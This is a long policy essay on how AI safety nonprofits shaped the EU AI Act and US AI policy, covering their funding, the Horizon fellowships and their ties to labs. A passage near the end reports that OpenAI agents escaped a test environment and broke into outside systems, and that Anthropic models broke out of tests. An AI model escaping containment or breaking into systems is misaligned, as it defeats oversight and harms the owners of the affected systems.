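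The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up just after Biden's order, survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 model evaluations and had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test some models before release. RAND can claim little credit for this. Matheny had asked Congress to give the centre's parent agency enough resources, but that is a common request. The figure of 10^26 remains in California's SB 53, but federal policy has since moved away from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 identifies frontier models through classified tests of their ability in cyber operations. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from CSIS, another Washington think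 tank, describes the order as largely spreading existing industry practice to more agencies.

### How general-purpose AI entered the EU Act

The Future of Life Institute was working on a law, which is harder to undo than an executive order. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose. For example, a tool for screening job applicants would count as high-risk. A language model that could screen applicants, write software and answer medical questions had no single purpose, and the proposal had no specific rules for such models.

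Slovenia, which was then chairing the Council of member states' governments, added an Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems" that November. It mostly exempted the original developer and placed duties on whoever put such a system to a regulated use. In May 2022 the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed to reverse this. A new definition in Article 3 would cover systems with many intended and unintended uses. Article 4a would require their developers to assess foreseeable misuse and keep checking for new risks. Article 4b would require an assessment involving an outside body before sale, and Article 4c would specify when a company adapting someone else's system shared the developer's duties.

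Others had raised the subject before the institute did. Its paper acknowledges the Slovenian article and credits Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, with an earlier version of its definition. The paper's main argument comes from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, which argued that small European firms could not by themselves make an American company's model comply with the law.

 

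France, which took over the chair of the Council from Slovenia in January 2022, was already considering moving the Slovenian article to Article 4a when the institute published its paper. The French draft in May put duties on original developers, and the member states agreed on a version of those duties in December. The institute's amendments also came out in May, so the dates cannot show that one caused the other.

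People involved give a more favourable account of the institute. Politico reported in November 2022 that it had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the Act over the previous year and had won arguments against Google and Microsoft. NEWS.am, which retold the article, said the institute's Brussels team had three people. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss who worked on the Act, called them "rather pragmatic", with legal and technical expertise, though sometimes "a bit too worried about technology". Zenner had no obvious reason to flatter the institute, but he was judging the quality of its advice and did not say which clauses it had changed.

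The institute also wanted a wider ban on manipulative AI. The Commission had proposed banning only "subliminal" methods, and Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work on the Act, was pushing to extend the ban. The final Act also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm.

General-purpose AI was already in the drafts when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, days after Politico's article, but the release explains much of what happened next. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted separate duties for foundation models, its term for models that other products build on. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, had also pressed for strict rules that April, in a brief with a Mozilla Foundation researcher among its authors and more than 50 signatories. The brief argued that the Act should cover general-purpose AI and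 that developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. These critics cared mainly about present harms such as discrimination, so pressure for the rules did not depend on worries about extinction.

### What the institute asked for and what it got

The institute updated its requests in July 2023 for the final negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) made six that are easy to check against the Act:

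| Request | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Regulate general-purpose AI in the law itself, without waiting for later measures | Met |
| Apply the same duties to all general-purpose AI | Not met: most models have light duties, and a few have heavier ones |
| Require outside assessment before release | Not met: developers evaluate their own models |
| Make developers check their customers | Not met |
| Remove the exemption for developers who rule out high-risk uses in their instructions | Met |
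| Create an independent EU agency for AI | Partly met: an AI Office inside the Commission |

Brakel and Uuk cited Anthropic and OpenAI in support of independent audits, and Microsoft and OpenAI in support of customer checks. The Act includes neither measure. If the institute was persuasive because it cited the labs, these proposals should have been the most likely to be adopted.

Similar wording can be misleading evidence of influence, as the definition of general-purpose AI shows. Brakel and Uuk suggested covering systems that can perform "a wide range of distinct and downstream tasks", regardless of how their makers sell them. The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model in much the same way. But Brakel and Uuk said their definition combined wording from the Council's and the Parliament's drafts, so the legislators may have reused their own words.

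Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the developer of such a model to notify the Commission. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform companies that build on them, respect copyright and summarise their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 54 requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU. Article 55 also requires testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk.

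Neither of the institute's two papers proposed a compute threshold. The EU's threshold, 10^25, is a tenth of the 10^26 in Biden's order. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) judged that 10^25 would capture the most advanced models then available, such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Alstott had described 10^26 as several times larger than any system yet made. The European rule therefore applied to models already on sale, while the American one would apply only to the next generation.

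### Who weakened the rules

The heavier duties nearly disappeared in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and negotiations stalled. The Future of Life Institute's *Save the EU AI Act* urged legislators to hold firm and circulated polling, expert statements and a comparison of the proposals. The institute blamed two years of lobbying by American technology companies, along with French and German AI firms. In December, negotiators agreed on the two levels of duties.

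*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, traces the change through drafts, company papers and records of lobbying meetings. Wang found that EU legislators resisted Google, Microsoft and other multinationals until June 2023, but gave way after two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, became heavily involved. Wang attributes the small firms' success to their access to national governments, the credibility of their technical information and a shared wish for European technological independence. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors lobbying, gives Big Tech more of the credit, arguing that Big Tech and the two firms captured the process together. Wang's explanation fits the timing better, because the American companies had been lobbying hard all along.

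Companies that train models thus had a large say in the final compromise, which gives some support to the claim that a safety group should train them too. But Mistral was only months old and well behind OpenAI and Google, which by Wang's account achieved less. French and German ministers wanted a national champion, which an American safety lab could not have been, even with a much better model.

The institute also spent very little on EU advocacy. It declared €446,619 for 2024, including salaries and a consultancy, and six staff equivalent to 3.25 full-time posts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*. The digital industry declared €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*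 reports that the industry has 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023. The industry's totals cover every digital law, so its advantage on the AI Act alone was smaller than the 250-to-1 spending ratio, but still large.

### The rules in late 2026

After the Act passed, debate turned to a voluntary code of practice that tells developers how to comply. The institute asked that the code require testing by qualified, independent third parties, according to the Bundestag lobby register's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex* (2025). Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported that large technology companies were lobbying to weaken the code. The version published in July 2025 calls for independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions. This is a weak form of what the institute had wanted in 2022, and others had wanted it too.

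The duties in Articles 53 to 55 have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models a year later. The everyday work of smaller developers shows little sign of the Act so far. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched over five million records on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, and found just over 1,500 that mentioned the Act. Some developers wrote that the Act did not apply to them because their model was not general-purpose.

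## Independence from AI companies: Horizon fellows, funding and inside information

The Center for AI Safety, RAND and the Future of Life Institute trained no frontier models, but their influence could still have come from companies that did. A group might rely on a lab's staff to do its work inside government, on the lab's money, or on its knowledge of what the newest models can do. Critics have made the charge about staff most forcefully against the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

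### How a Horizon fellowship works

Horizon chooses fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to its call for the 2027 cohort, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Successful applicants train part-time for about three months in how the federal government works and how to write for it. They then approach the offices they would like to join, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. The office decides whether to make an offer. Horizon pays the fellow's salary, $130,000 a year at the standard level, and the host office directs and supervises the work. Most placements last a year, with a possible second year.

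According to Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 is the law that lets a nonprofit pay people who work in Congress or a federal agency. The arrangement predates Horizon, and TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund congressional fellows.

### Where the fellows went and what they did

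Politico found Horizon fellows in the offices of senators who were shaping AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was working on AI legislation with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each of those three had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just published a plan to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows had worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

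The evidence that fellows wrote bills is weaker. Politico cited a web page on which Open Philanthropy, Horizon's first funder, said that fellows would be "drafting legislation", but this only describes what the job was expected to involve. It also cited photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI, which show only that they attended. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's office said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy, and an aide at the Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about chips and science. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply.

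A placement is therefore good evidence that a fellow had access, but showing influence would require knowing what the office would have done with a different aide. The office chooses the fellow, and it probably picks someone who suits what it already wants to do. Blumenthal's plan also had other possible sources, since Sam Altman and RAND's Jeff Alstott had both promoted licensing that spring.

The link between fellows and policy is somewhat closer for export controls on advanced chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee whose work included "supporting export controls". Another fellow studied export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill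 in August 2025 to give American customers priority for the best chips, but his office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told Politico that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Open Philanthropy wrote, in a document last updated in August 2022, that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it expected no particular worldview. Early recruitment may well have leaned towards people with those interests. But the fellows have not acted as a bloc, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. Zwetsloot's example of a first-year success, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand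 A.I.?* (2023), was a fellow who helped run a federal programme of free COVID tests and masks.

By July 2026, Horizon said it had grown to more than 100 fellows and alumni, and that over 90% of its alumni had gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. It is hard to tell how much the fellowship contributed to that percentage, because Horizon selects people who will accept public salaries in the long run, and many of them might have entered government anyway. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, judged in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that it was too early to say how much the fellowship changes careers, although the fellows it interviewed thought the fellowship had changed theirs. Horizon has not tied itself to one party. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

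Some fellows have come from AI companies, and Zwetsloot worked at OpenAI as a contractor for a few months. He said former employees are sometimes quite critical of these companies because of what they saw there. That is plausible, but it doesn't remove the dependence, because a fellow whom an office values for knowing how OpenAI works owes part of that usefulness to OpenAI.

### The shared funder

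Most of the money at issue comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Politico reported many of its grants, and Open Philanthropy announced a further gift to RAND. Good Ventures, the couple's other foundation, records another in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025).

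| Recipient | Grants |
|---|---|
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million for the first fellows, 2022; $11.8 million from Good Ventures, 2023 |
| RAND | $5.5 million for AI risks, April 2023; $10 million for biosecurity, May 2023; a later gift of $10.5 million; $2.5 million, May 2025 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million before its launch in 2019; $42 million in 2021 |
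| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million, 2022 |

Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. Outsiders can only partly check this, because its largest gifts in 2024, of $7.5 million and $3.4 million, came through donor-advised funds, according to tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Donor-advised funds are charities that pass on money at a donor's suggestion, and the filings name the fund rather than the donor.

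Open Philanthropy also had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which its spokesman, Mike Levine, described as a grant for safety work and not an investment. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's AI governance grants and recommended the later gifts to RAND, was one of Anthropic's four board members when Politico published its investigation in October 2023. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-person body that helps oversee the company, in September 2023. RAND called him a "financially disinterested trustee", and Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic either.

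### Is this a conflict of interest?

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and described the fellowships as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's independent ethics office, objected more to routing the money through Horizon, which he thought looked like an attempt to hide its source. He wanted full disclosure. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that large AI companies were shaping the Biden administration's policy "from the inside".

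In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published documents about one such appointment. Matheny had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to hire Ben Buchanan from CSET, which Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep. But the same documents show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his time. Buchanan said he answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them.

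A company controls a group if it can appoint the group's leaders, approve its positions or cut off its funding. No critic has produced evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI could do any of these things to Horizon, RAND or the Center for AI Safety. Critics have documented a shared funder, Dustin Moskovitz, who backed both a lab and several think tanks because he was worried about AI. This is still a conflict of interest worth disclosing. His stake in Anthropic had reportedly reached about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit from it personally, but his charity will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

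These groups have backed rules that the labs disliked, which suggests that the labs did not control them through their funder. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed and Anthropic wanted to weaken. Alstott circulated his licensing plan in the same month that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million, and Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing two months later. This evidence is limited, however, because the labs disagree so often that almost any proposal will suit one of them. Altman, for example, favoured licensing.

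The test also covers only the period on record. Companies now spend on AI politics directly. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman) reports that Anthropic made a large donation to a political group that competes with one backed by OpenAI. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes the newest version of the accusation. A safety group that took such money from a company would find it much harder to show its independence than one that shares a donor with a lab.

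### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

Some critics think warnings of extinction help the labs no matter who gives them, so the labs have no need to control anyone. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI executives with tobacco executives, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to a catastrophe that may never happen, so that discrimination and deepfakes look minor and only the companies seem able to manage the danger. He notes that executives who signed the March 2023 call for a pause did not pause, and that Ursula von der Leyen praised voluntary rules seconds after quoting the extinction statement. He attributes that statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, though the Center for AI Safety organised it.

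Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that she expected licensing to entrench the few companies able to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, told Politico that year he feared Congress would get "one shot" at the subject before losing interest, and would use it on science fiction. Levine replied that rules aimed only at frontier models put the costs on companies with vast resources and spare start-ups. He is right about a reporting duty above 10^26 operations, but licensing would also affect start-ups, because any that wanted to catch up would eventually need a licence.

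The industry's conduct is the best answer to Kayser-Bril. If fear of extinction protected AI companies from regulation, they should have welcomed it. Instead, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* found that IBM and its allies spent months in 2024 persuading legislators that the fear was exaggerated. The EU also kept its rules on uses such as hiring when it added duties for general-purpose models to the same law. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that AI stocks fell worldwide in September 2026 after several lab chiefs called for slower development. By then, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), opponents of regulation were attacking effective altruism to discredit worry about AI before it could lead to legislation.

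Venkatasubramanian's point about attention survives this reply. If lobbying works as a subsidy, free help with AI risk can still crowd out other issues.

### What moved Congress in 2026

The safety groups seem most dependent on AI companies for information. In 2024 Representative Ted Lieu asked what harm a law on frontier models would prevent. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, saying that the danger was "no longer theoretical". No think tank's report had that effect on him. The bill revived an idea from SB 1047, but only after an accident at a lab.

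The following week, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped to organise it. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Justin Wang, 2026), an article in a Stanford student newspaper, presents the letter as part of a premeditated campaign. Its evidence is mostly shared donors, old jobs and political contributions, which show that the organisers knew one another and agreed, but not that they planned a campaign. The episode does show nonprofits helping to organise a letter whose authority came from the lab employees who signed it.

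In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the response to Coxon's post with the response to earlier resignations. It had more than 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar complaint when he left OpenAI in 2024. Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon's account, which no outside group could have arranged. But Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered more than the argument, because public opinion had turned against data centres that spring and many people were already angry with the industry. People inside labs had been giving warnings since 2023, usually with much less effect.

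Accounts differ on how Coxon's resignation affected the Senate. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, says it largely motivated a bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. Gold, whose report LaCasse was summarising, wrote that the resignation had jolted lawmakers, but that the bill was already in the works and both labs and advocacy groups were commenting on the draft. The resignation probably added urgency to a bill that others had begun. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

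House members paid attention to the incidents for longer. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that when 26 members formed an AI safety caucus in November, their announcement cited the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had broken out of tests. Legislators were relying on facts that companies had chosen to publish. To learn more, Senator Josh Hawley had to send OpenAI 16 questions.

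Outsiders still helped explain those facts. For a closed briefing in September, Senator Bernie Sanders invited Hinton, Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Cotra's case suggests that outsiders need access to the evidence more than they need a frontier model of their own. An investigation or a reporting law can provide that access.

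### A lab chief's own proposals

Dario Amodei had ample inside information. In September 2026 he and Altman called for slower development, and President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

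David Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture, and the plan was poorly received outside the company. A nonprofit making the same proposals would have been harder to accuse of writing rules for its own benefit, but it would have received far less press coverage. Much of Amodei's list was not new, since the coalition that wrote to the Senate in September had already asked for independent evaluation. The draft SAFE AI Act includes evaluators inside AI companies, as Amodei wanted, but nothing public shows that the idea came from him.
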